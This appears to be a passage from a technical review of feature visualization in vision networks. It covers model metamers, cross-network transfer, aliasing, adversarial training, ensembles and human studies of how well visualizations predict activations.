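| Unrelated feature | −2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

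The stripe detector has the higher activation and the nearer peak, and a person would see stripes. But Grad-IFV returns the unrelated feature because its gradient is smaller. The detectors differ only in their response to a barely visible pattern, but B's detector is very sensitive to it.

Researchers test transfer by comparing B's activations for the image with its activations for natural images, by checking whether B assigns the image to the right class, or by asking people what the image shows. The stripe image would pass all three tests, so passing them doesn't show that an image is near an optimum in B. Failure is more informative, because an image that B doesn't classify as a dog is unlikely to be near the peak of B's dog score.

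### Model metamers

Most of the evidence comes from *model metamers*, which are synthetic inputs that produce nearly the same activations in a network as natural inputs do, although they differ physically. The term comes from the study of colour vision, where metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same to people.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, start with a photograph and record its activations Φ₀ at one stage of a network. They then take an image of faint random noise and change it by gradient descent to minimize

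‖Φ(I) − Φ₀‖ / ‖Φ₀‖

This is feature inversion without a penalty on unnatural images. Such penalties were left out on purpose, because a prior can make an image look natural even if the network doesn't require it.

Feather and colleagues ran 24,000 steps for each image and halved the maximum step size every 3,000 steps. Many ReLU units were off for the initial noise and had no gradient, so they set the derivative of the ReLUs at the matched stage to 1 everywhere. They kept a metamer only if the network assigned it to the same class as the photograph and if, on three measures of similarity, its activations were far closer to the photograph's than the activations of random pairs of images were to each other.

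If an image matches the photograph at one stage of a feedforward network, it also matches at every later stage, but it can differ at earlier ones. Metamers from late stages can therefore look very different from the photograph, while those from early stages have to stay close to it.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* that if the input has d variables and the Jacobian has rank r, small changes in d − r independent directions leave the activations almost unchanged. They derived this for networks that process graphs, but the argument holds for any smooth function. For a network that maps a 224 × 224 colour image to 1,000 class scores, there are at least 149,528 such directions out of 150,528.

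A second network, B, with 1,000 scores has just as many free directions as A, and the two must share at least 148,528 of them, which is almost all. A small change in these shared directions affects neither network's scores. But an image that starts as noise differs from the photograph in all directions at once, including the up to 1,000 or so that matter to B and not to A, and that can be enough to change B's output completely.

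Metamers and feature visualizations contain noise for different reasons. In a visualization, the fine patterns appear because they raise the activation. In a metamer, some noise remains because the network doesn't respond to it, and some reproduces the photograph's activations without its shapes. Metamers are therefore only indirect evidence about Reinbold and Westermann's images, although both kinds of noise depend on the network.

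### Recognition by people

Feather and colleagues used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bears, bicycles and ovens. Online participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise image, and clicked one of 16 category icons. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. People in a laboratory pilot of the same task classified 89% of natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

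People recognized metamers from the early stages of ordinary classifiers, but recognition fell at later stages and was near chance at the last ones. The networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the original photographs. This happened in all ten standard networks, including five trained on larger datasets. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and participants' wrong answers showed no reliable pattern to suggest they had seen some other object.

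Poor optimization doesn't explain the result. The activations usually matched with correlations close to 1, and small differences in how well they matched didn't predict which metamers people recognized. Other optimization settings changed how the metamers looked but not how poorly people recognized them.

People also mostly couldn't recognize late-stage metamers from four *self-supervised* networks, which learn without labels that different crops of a photograph belong together, so the use of class labels in training isn't the cause either. Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained on photographs with altered textures, which makes shape more important. These networks' metamers were no easier to recognize, so the cause isn't classifiers' tendency to rely on texture more than shape.

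### Recognition by other networks

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the other networks. The others generally couldn't classify metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet50. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognized were largely the same ones that people recognized.

Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has *idiosyncratic invariances*, meaning that it ignores changes that matter both to people and to other networks. If all networks had ignored the same things, each network's metamers would have worked for the others, even if people found them meaningless. Individual people might have such peculiarities too, and nobody can rule this out because we can't make metamers for a human brain. Feather and colleagues argue that a recognition system doesn't need these peculiarities, since changes in the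 networks' design and training made them much weaker.

In an earlier paper, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) also report that recognition by other networks fell off at roughly the same depth as recognition by people.

For Grad-IFV, the poor transfer between networks matters more than the gap between networks and people. Late layers contain the features researchers most want to compare, such as detectors for whole objects. If an image reproduces every activation at a late stage of network A and network B still can't classify it, there is little reason to expect an image that only maximizes one of A's features to be near an optimum in B.

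### Networks with less aliasing

Strides and pooling leave high-frequency patterns in the gradient. They can also make a coarse pattern and a fine one indistinguishable. Suppose a layer keeps only every second pixel of the row

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1

The layer keeps 0, 0, 0, the same as it would from a black row. If the pattern moves by one pixel, the layer gets 1, 1, 1, the same as from a white row. This confusion is called *aliasing*. Averaging each pair of pixels before discarding half of them gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 in both cases. The layer can then distinguish the pattern from black or white, but not from plain grey.

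Averaging also changes the gradient. Without it, backpropagation gives the six pixels gradients of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, so the optimizer produces a fine pattern even when a brighter row would be enough. With averaging, every pixel gets 0.5. Noise from the starting image may remain, but the optimizer doesn't strengthen it.

Feather and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 on networks that process sound. When they changed the architecture to reduce aliasing from pooling, people recognized more of the metamers, but those from the deepest layers remained unrecognizable.

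The 2023 study repeated the test with images. LowpassAlexNet is a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, with filters that reduce aliasing. People recognized its metamers from intermediate stages much more easily, and other networks recognized them better too. Aliasing is therefore one reason images fail to transfer, which fits Muzellec and colleagues' finding that strides and max-pooling add high frequencies to the gradient. Metamers from the final stages improved little, so the failures there must have another cause.

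The study also compared LowpassAlexNet with VOneAlexNet, whose first block imitates the primary visual cortex with fixed edge filters and noise. The two networks resisted adversarial attacks equally well, but LowpassAlexNet's metamers were more recognizable, so its advantage can't be due to robustness alone.

### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* changes what a network learns instead of how it is built. At each training step, a program looks for a small change δ that makes the network's error on a photograph as large as possible. The network then learns to give the changed photograph its original label. Written as a formula, training looks for the weights w that achieve

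min E[ max loss(I + δ, c; w) ]

Here c is the correct class, the minimum is over w, the average E is over the training photographs, and the maximum is over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in the image, and a linear approximation shows why. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a small change δ adds about g · δ to the loss. The worst δ of length ε points along g and adds about ε‖g‖, so adversarial training penalizes the length of g.

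A random change of the same length has much less effect. In an image with d variables, g · δ is typically about ε‖g‖/√d. With 150,528 variables, that is 388 times smaller than the worst case, so training with random noise does very little to reduce the gradient.

The two-class classifier from the discussion of non-robust features shows what happens to the gradient. Its class means, ±1 along direction A and ±0.05 along direction B, were each one standard deviation from zero. Suppose an adversary may move each image by up to 0.1. That is enough to turn one class's mean along B into the other's, while along A it makes little difference. The best linear classifiers with and without the adversary are:

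| Training | Gradient along A and B | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 20) | 92% | 50% |
| Adversarial | (1, 0.6) | 85% | 82% |

Adversarial training cuts the weight along B from 20 to about 0.6. If A is the visible difference between the classes and B is a faint high-frequency pattern, following the gradient after this training would mostly add the visible difference, instead of mostly adding noise as before. People call such gradients *perceptually aligned*. Serrurier and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz networks, which limit the gradient by design, had a similar advantage.

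Earlier visualizations had suggested that adversarial training might make a network's representations more like people's, but nobody had measured whether people recognize the metamers of adversarially trained networks. Feather and colleagues tested five such vision networks, which differed in architecture and in the size of the perturbations used in training. People recognized each network's metamers significantly better than those of the corresponding ordinary network. As the calculation would suggest, training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have this benefit. Other networks also recognized the metamers better, which suggests that adversarial training removes peculiarities of individual networks.

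Even so, people couldn't recognize some of the late-stage metamers. The scores probably make the metamers seem clearer than they are, because with only 16 answers to choose from, participants can beat chance even on badly distorted images.

### Smoother images from an ordinary network

Adversarial training seems to help by more than making images smoother. Feather and colleagues applied Mahendran and Vedaldi's two smoothness penalties, total variation and the α-norm, to an ordinary AlexNet. Recognition of its metamers improved, but the metamers of the adversarially trained network were still clearly better.

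The penalties can hide noise in the picture without changing what the network responds to, but they also made it harder to match the activations. With the strongest total variation penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first ReLU stage passed the checks for a successful match, so Feather and colleagues used weaker penalties for the early stages. Even the metamers that passed tended to match less well than those made without penalties.

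### Robustness alone doesn't predict transfer

Across 26 vision networks, robustness to attacks and human recognition of final-stage metamers correlated at 0.73. Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks trained adversarially and those that weren't. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Choosing the most robust network therefore doesn't guarantee the most recognizable images. Feather and colleagues suspect that something in the training procedure, apart from the robustness it produces, makes metamers more recognizable, but they don't know what.

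In their experiments with sound, the speech networks first convert the sound wave into a *cochleagram*, which shows how loud each pitch is over time, much as the inner ear does. Training with adversarial changes to the cochleagram led to more recognizable metamers than training with adversarial changes to the sound wave. So it seems to matter where the changes are made, and for images they are usually made to the pixels.

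Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, studied the gap between networks and people by measuring people's sensitivity to changes in an image. They chose an adversarially trained ResNet50 because earlier work had found it closest to human metamers, and used it to change a photograph step by step along directions defined by the network's early, middle or late layers. Participants compared images while the program adjusted the size of the change to find the point at which they could tell the difference.

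People were less sensitive to changes based on early layers than to those based on late layers. Kamao and colleagues take this to mean that the network's early layers match human perception less well. This can be reconciled with Feather and colleagues' finding that early-stage metamers were easy to recognize, because the two studies used different tests. Feather and colleagues looked for images that produce the same response in the network but look different to people, whereas Kamao and colleagues looked for changes that alter the network's response but that people miss. An early layer can keep nearly everything in a photograph, including details that people don't notice, so it can do well on the first test and badly on the second. The comparison between layers also depends on how changes in each layer are scaled. Kamao and colleagues used the natural variation across 1,000 photographs, which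 is reasonable but not the only option.

This kind of fine detail is also a problem for Grad-IFV. Even in a network whose late-stage metamers people can often recognize, early layers may respond to changes that nobody can see, and these changes can add to the gradient.

### Ensembles

Another approach is to optimize one image with several networks, so that patterns peculiar to any one of them don't dominate. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) switches networks every ten gradient steps, for 40,000 steps in total. Each network's steps bring its activations for the image closer to its activations for a target photograph shared by all the networks.

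They compared four ensembles with two single networks, VGG19 and the transformer ViT-B:

| Ensemble | Members |
|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet50, ResNet18 |
| Robust convolutional networks | robust versions of ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet and ResNet18 |
| Transformers | DeiT-S, ViT-B, Swin-B, XCiT-S |
| Robust transformers | robust versions of the same four transformers |

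They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. To measure transfer, they ran the metamers through around 25 networks that weren't used to make them and counted how often these networks gave the expected class.

All the ensembles and both single networks produced recognizable metamers from early layers. At 80% depth, the single networks' metamers were unrecognizable, while both ensembles of convolutional networks still produced metamers that other networks classified well. Lukas and colleagues report average accuracies of 48% for early layers, 55% for middle layers and 42% for late layers. In most of their earlier experiments, accuracy on late-layer metamers was below 20%. Accuracy depended heavily on which network received the image, with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points for late layers.

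Late-layer metamers from ensembles of ordinary transformers neither looked natural nor transferred well to other networks. Those from the robust transformers looked very natural and closely resembled the original photographs, but other networks often misclassified them. Lukas and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the attention mechanism, which relates all parts of the image to each other, preserves natural textures but loses small details that convolutional networks need.

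The result also shows a weakness in using networks to test whether metamers are recognizable. Feather and colleagues found that networks and people mostly recognize the same metamers. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition only with networks, and they acknowledge that a small shift away from ordinary photographs can make a network fail on an image that people find clear. People might recognize the robust transformers' metamers. A natural appearance doesn't guarantee that an image works for another network.

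The comparison between single networks and ensembles also has a possible confound. VGG19 isn't in either convolutional ensemble, so some of the ensembles' improvement over it could come from the choice of networks rather than their number.

Metamers from the robust convolutional ensemble had a repeating checkerboard pattern, most visible in bright areas such as the sky. Lukas and colleagues attribute it to overlapping convolutions, the same cause Odena and colleagues described. An ensemble can cancel only patterns that differ between its networks, so a pattern they share remains.

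### Would an ensemble image suit Grad-IFV?

Optimizing an image for an ensemble may do little to reduce the gradient in each network, as the stripe detectors show. Gradient ascent on the sum of A's and B's detectors ends at c = 1, h = 0, halfway between the fine patterns that the two prefer. Along the fine pattern, the gradient there is 5 in A and −5 in B, which cancel only in the sum. In B, the unrelated feature has a gradient of length 2 at this image, so Grad-IFV still picks the wrong feature, even though B's detector was used to make the image.

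For a network outside the ensemble, the gain is smaller than one might hope. Suppose the preferred strength of the fine pattern varies independently from network to network with standard deviation s, and all detectors are equally sensitive to it. An image made with n networks has the average of their preferred strengths, so its typical distance from a new network's preferred strength is

s √(1 + 1/n)

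With one network this is 1.41s, and with four it is 1.12s, a drop of about 21%. The gradient in the new network falls by the same proportion. Adding more networks can never reduce either by more than 29%, because the new network still has its own optimum. Recognition can improve much more, since a correct classification only requires the image to be on the right side of a boundary.

Using an ensemble to visualize a hidden feature is also circular. Each network in the ensemble needs a target. For metamers, the target is the network's own activations for the photograph, and for class scores it is the label. But for a hidden feature of A, someone has to decide in advance which feature of B corresponds to it, which is what Reinbold and Westermann wanted to learn from the inversion.

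Making the receiving network less sensitive has a larger effect in this example. Reinbold suggested trying adversarial training. If it lowered the curvature of B's stripe detector along the fine pattern from 100 to 1 without moving its peak, the gradient at A's original image would fall from 10 to 0.1, far below the unrelated feature's 2, and Grad-IFV would return the right answer. The example is optimistic, though, because adversarial training makes class scores less sensitive to small changes around training photographs, and it may not do the same for a hidden channel at an artificial image.

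A simple, direct test would be to visualize class scores in one adversarially trained network, apply Grad-IFV in another, and count how often it returns the same class. Running the ascent again in the second network would show how far each image has to move to reach an optimum there. Neither measurement was made in the metamer studies.

### Does the remedy remove what the network relies on?

Adversarial training produces a different network. In the two-class example, part of the ordinary classifier's 92% accuracy came from direction B, while the robust classifier used much less of that information and reached 85%. An image made with the robust classifier shows mainly direction A, which is accurate for that classifier but leaves out the ordinary one's use of B. Ilyas and colleagues used mislabelled training sets to show that real classifiers rely on such invisible patterns to classify ordinary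 photographs.

Optimizing an image for an ensemble doesn't change the networks, but the resulting image shows only what they have in common. This may include patterns that people can't see. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same adversarial change can fool networks trained on different data, so networks evidently share some fine patterns, and an ensemble should keep them. But the ensemble suppresses patterns that only one network responds to, and such a pattern may be why that network misread a particular photograph.

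Losing patterns that only network A responds to matters less when matching features between networks, because those patterns have no counterpart in B. But two features that agree on everything the cleaned image shows could still respond quite differently to photographs, because each also depends on fine detail that the image no longer contains.

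## Do cleaner visualizations tell people more about the network?

A cleaner visualization is more informative only if it helps people predict what the network does. Researchers have tested whether visualizations help by asking people to predict how strongly photographs activate a feature. They do help, but real photographs that strongly activate the feature help at least as much. Almost all of these experiments used visualizations from which regularization had already removed much of the noise, so they provide little evidence about whether removing it makes a difference.

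### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people can predict activations inside a network. Participants saw reference images for one channel of GoogLeNet, usually nine that activate it most and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs also activates the channel strongly, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues.

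| Reference images | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine highest and nine lowest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine highest and nine lowest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One highest, second experiment | about 65% | 73% |

Participants did little better than chance without any reference images, so the synthetic images did help. But participants did clearly better with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, than with synthetic images. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random channels, and the difference wasn't significant.

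Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test also consists of photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. That's reasonable, but the experiment can't show whether synthetic images are better for predicting responses to unnatural images. The accuracies are also close to an upper limit because the two test photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range.

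### Covering part of a photograph

Visualizations are supposed to separate what activates a feature from what merely accompanies it, such as a dog from the grass it stands on. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel, made two copies, and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a channel detects dogs' heads should choose the copy in which the head is still visible.

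The experiment had 323 online participants, each of whom saw only one kind of reference image. Participants gave correct answers 67% of the time with synthetic images, compared with 60% without references. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and partly blurred photographs all gave 66% to 67%. The two lead authors also took the test and did about as well with every kind of reference.

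The result doesn't support the idea that synthetic images are better at isolating causes, but the test may not be sensitive enough to detect a real advantage. Even the blurred photographs didn't help more than the others, although they were sharp only at the patch that mattered most to the channel, which practically points to the answer.

Neither experiment compared noisy visualizations with clean ones. Fel and colleagues' study of MACO came closest, but it compared whole methods and didn't isolate the effect of removing noise.

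### Shortcuts in the test

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine networks using the task of choosing between two photographs. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made features easier to interpret, and the newest networks appeared harder to interpret than older ones.

Participants in this kind of test can sometimes choose correctly without knowing what the feature detects. For example, if the images that activate the feature least show corn, and one of the two test photographs also shows corn, they can pick the other one. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* measured this effect in a control experiment that replaced the most activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, at place 25,000 of 50,000. These images contain almost no information about the feature, so participants should have been right half the time.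 They were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

The original scores for these networks were 83% and 80%. Subtracting the control scores leaves 23 points for the ResNet50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order. But subtraction isn't the only possible correction. Suppose a participant understands the feature in a share k of the trials and relies on the loophole in the rest. With b for the control score, the accuracy is then

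b + (1 − b)k

and k is about 57% for both networks. The control experiment therefore shows that raw scores can mislead, but not that the transformer is easier to interpret.

Borowski and colleagues also ran trials without the least activating images, so participants couldn't answer by elimination. Photographs still gave better results than synthetic images, which shows that their advantage doesn't depend on that strategy.

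*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the most active spot, the median click scored between 71 and 86, depending on the network:

| Network | Training | Click score |
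|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 |
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 |

Networks whose features are active only in small regions of an image had higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Six networks are too few to establish the cause, but a feature that is active all over an image is probably hard to explain even when its visualization is clean.

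Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their understanding. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features (3.68 out of 5), even though DINOv2 had the lowest click score and their descriptions of its features agreed least. This is a reason not to judge a visualization method by how understandable its pictures feel. But the study can't show how much the synthetic images contributed, because participants always saw them with photographs and heatmaps.

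### Right predictions for the wrong reason

Even a correct prediction doesn't prove that someone has understood a feature. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated a similar problem with classifiers instead of people. They trained a linear classifier to detect a concept, such as a horse, from a ResNet50's activations. They then collected photographs without horses that this classifier had mistaken for horses, and trained a second classifier to recognize those photographs.

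The second classifier had no horses in its training data, so it could learn only things that tend to accompany or resemble them. It still detected horses well. Over 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way averaged 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary ones and 50% for guessing.

People could succeed in the same way. If cows usually stand on grass, a participant who mistakes a grass detector for a cow detector will often choose the right photograph. The test with covered squares is stricter, because a square can hide the cow and leave the grass visible.

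### Different paths through the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, studied how the network itself responds to visualizations. They first showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualizations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images. They then asked whether visualizations are reliable when nobody has tampered with the network.

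Geirhos and colleagues used the last layer of GoogLeNet, where we know what each unit should detect because it corresponds to one class. If a visualization of the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats in photographs, the visualization and the photographs should activate similar units in earlier layers. For every layer, they therefore computed the rank correlation between the activations from a visualization and those from photographs of its class.

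Each visualization's correlation is rescaled so that 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average between photographs of different classes. For example, if these two averages were 0.5 and 0.3, a visualization with a correlation of 0.32 would score 0.1.

The test covered ten random classes with ten visualizations each. Through the first two thirds of the network, the score was around zero, meaning that a visualization of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of flowers or pizza were. The score rose only in the last third. The visualizations came from the usual method, which includes random transformations, so regularization hadn't solved the problem.

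Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would do badly on this comparison. They used two other collections of photographs, one containing only classes that the network never saw in training. Through most of the network, two photographs of the same unfamiliar class were still more similar to each other than visualizations were to photographs of their class.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which comes from one network, one visualization method and only the last layer's units. The measure also compares activations position by position, so a visualization with cat faces scattered across it could score lower than a photograph with one cat in the middle, even if both contain the same features. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a visualization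 is simply a purer version of what the network finds in photographs.

A high score wouldn't prove that a visualization is accurate. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass, with a visualization that shows a realistic cow on grass. The image would pass the test even though the cow has nothing to do with the unit. A strong image prior could therefore raise the score by making images more natural without making them more accurate.

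### How much does a maximum determine?

Geirhos and colleagues also consider a perfect visualization, in which gradient ascent and descent find exactly the images where a feature's activation is highest and lowest, and both activations are known. They ask how well someone could then predict the feature's activation for any other image.

A simple strategy is to always guess halfway between the highest and lowest activation, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee anything better without strong assumptions about the feature.

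Two functions of a single pixel v between 0 and 1 are enough to show why:

max(0, 2v − 1) and min(1, 2v)

Both functions reach their lowest value, 0, at v = 0 and their highest value, 1, at v = 1, so they can have the same visualization. But at v = 0.5, the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so any single prediction of the value there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Each function also has a flat part where other pixel values are equally good optima, but giving the flat parts a very slight slope removes these ties and hardly changes the argument.

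A small ReLU network can compute either function, so knowing that the feature belongs to a neural network doesn't help. It doesn't help to know that the feature never decreases as pixels get brighter, because both functions have that property too. Other assumptions do make a difference:

| Assumption about the feature | Error that no strategy can rule out |
|---|---|
| None | half the range |
| It belongs to a neural network | half the range |
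| It never decreases as pixels get brighter | half the range |
| It is convex (curves upwards everywhere) | at least a quarter of the range |
| It is a straight line in one variable | none |

A limit on steepness helps only if it is tight. If the slope in the example can't exceed 1, the function has to be v, since no other function can rise from 0 to 1 within that limit. With a limit of 2, both of the original functions are possible.

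Even a linear feature can have an ambiguous visualization if it depends on more than one pixel. The functions 0.9p + 0.1q and 0.1p + 0.9q are both lowest when pixels p and q are black and highest when they are white. The visualization is two white pixels in either case, and doesn't show which pixel matters more.

This ambiguity disappears if the search limits the overall size of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, rather than limiting each pixel separately. The best image for the first function is then proportional to (0.9, 0.1), which shows that p matters nine times as much as q. Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularization can help with linear functions in this way. Regularization can therefore make an image more informative as well as nicer to look at, although this benefit is unrelated to noise.

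The theorem is about the worst case, the largest error over all possible images, so someone who predicts every photograph correctly but a single noise image badly has still failed. It also doesn't establish how often training produces features as hard to predict as the ones in the proof. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance, so extrapolating from a visualization to photographs often works. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because their theorem allows correct predictions for some features. But nobody knows how to tell in advance which features those are.

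If simple functions are easier to predict, then features that behave almost linearly should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues looked for this pattern in 84 units of GoogLeNet. They started gradient ascent from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next. People tended to do better on units whose gradient turned less at the start, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation was weaker over all 512 steps, and another measure of how straight the path was showed no relationship. They call this preliminary evidence.

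### Stronger than a photograph

Optimized images often activate a feature far more than photographs do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) gives a recent example. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts brain activity from the features of a video model. Bladon and Bent built images for seven brain regions whose preferences neuroscientists already know, so they had a rough answer to compare the images with. One region was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects.

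The ascent maximized the predicted activity in the chosen region minus the average elsewhere in the cortex. It adjusted the waves that make up a greyscale image and used no generator or other model of natural images, so a learned image prior couldn't have supplied the faces. The predicted responses of the face area, on a scale where zero is average activity, were:

| Image | Predicted response |
|---|---|
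| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The predicted response to the optimized image was about four times the predicted response to the photograph. The optimized image still had recognizable facial features, as did the images from other random starts, which showed eyes, nose ridges and the outlines of mouths or jaws. An image can therefore produce a much higher predicted response than a photograph and still indicate the right category.

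The comparison uses only one photograph and one drawing, and the network predicted all the responses, since nobody showed these images to a person in a scanner. Bladon and Bent judged the images themselves, and they knew which region each one was for. In their overview of the results, they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face they had produced.

Results for the other regions were mixed. Images for the early visual areas progressed from small edges to larger patterns, as expected. A motion area produced streaks that looked like frozen movement. But the images for a region that responds to places showed parallel lines, and probably no one would guess "places" from them. Bladon and Bent don't claim that these images look like scenes.

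They also tried the face area in colour. The predicted response was almost the same, at 0.343, but a layer of high-frequency texture covered the face. They consider the greyscale response a more faithful measure of how strongly the network responds to faces. Greyscale removed the visible texture with almost no loss of activation. But the response to the greyscale image was still four times the response to the photograph, and some of that excess could come from patterns that people don't notice. The image with the highest response also wasn't clearly the most face-like, so high activation didn't guarantee a clear picture.

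A toy feature shows why the picture and its activation aren't enough to settle this. Suppose the activation is e + 3t, where e is the strength of facial shapes and t is the strength of a faint texture. An ordinary portrait has e = 1 and t = 0, so its activation is 1. Two very different images both reach 4:

| Image | e | t | Activation | Activation without the texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face with texture | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
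| Exaggerated face | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Someone looking at the first image would see a face with some grain and would probably attribute the whole activation to the face, although three quarters of it comes from the grain. Removing the grain and measuring the activation again would show how much the grain contributes.

Whether the cleaned image is more informative depends on what people want to predict. If t is always close to zero in photographs, a clean picture of a face is enough to predict how the feature responds to them, and the texture only distracts. But the clean picture doesn't show that an almost invisible change to a photograph could activate the feature more than a face does.
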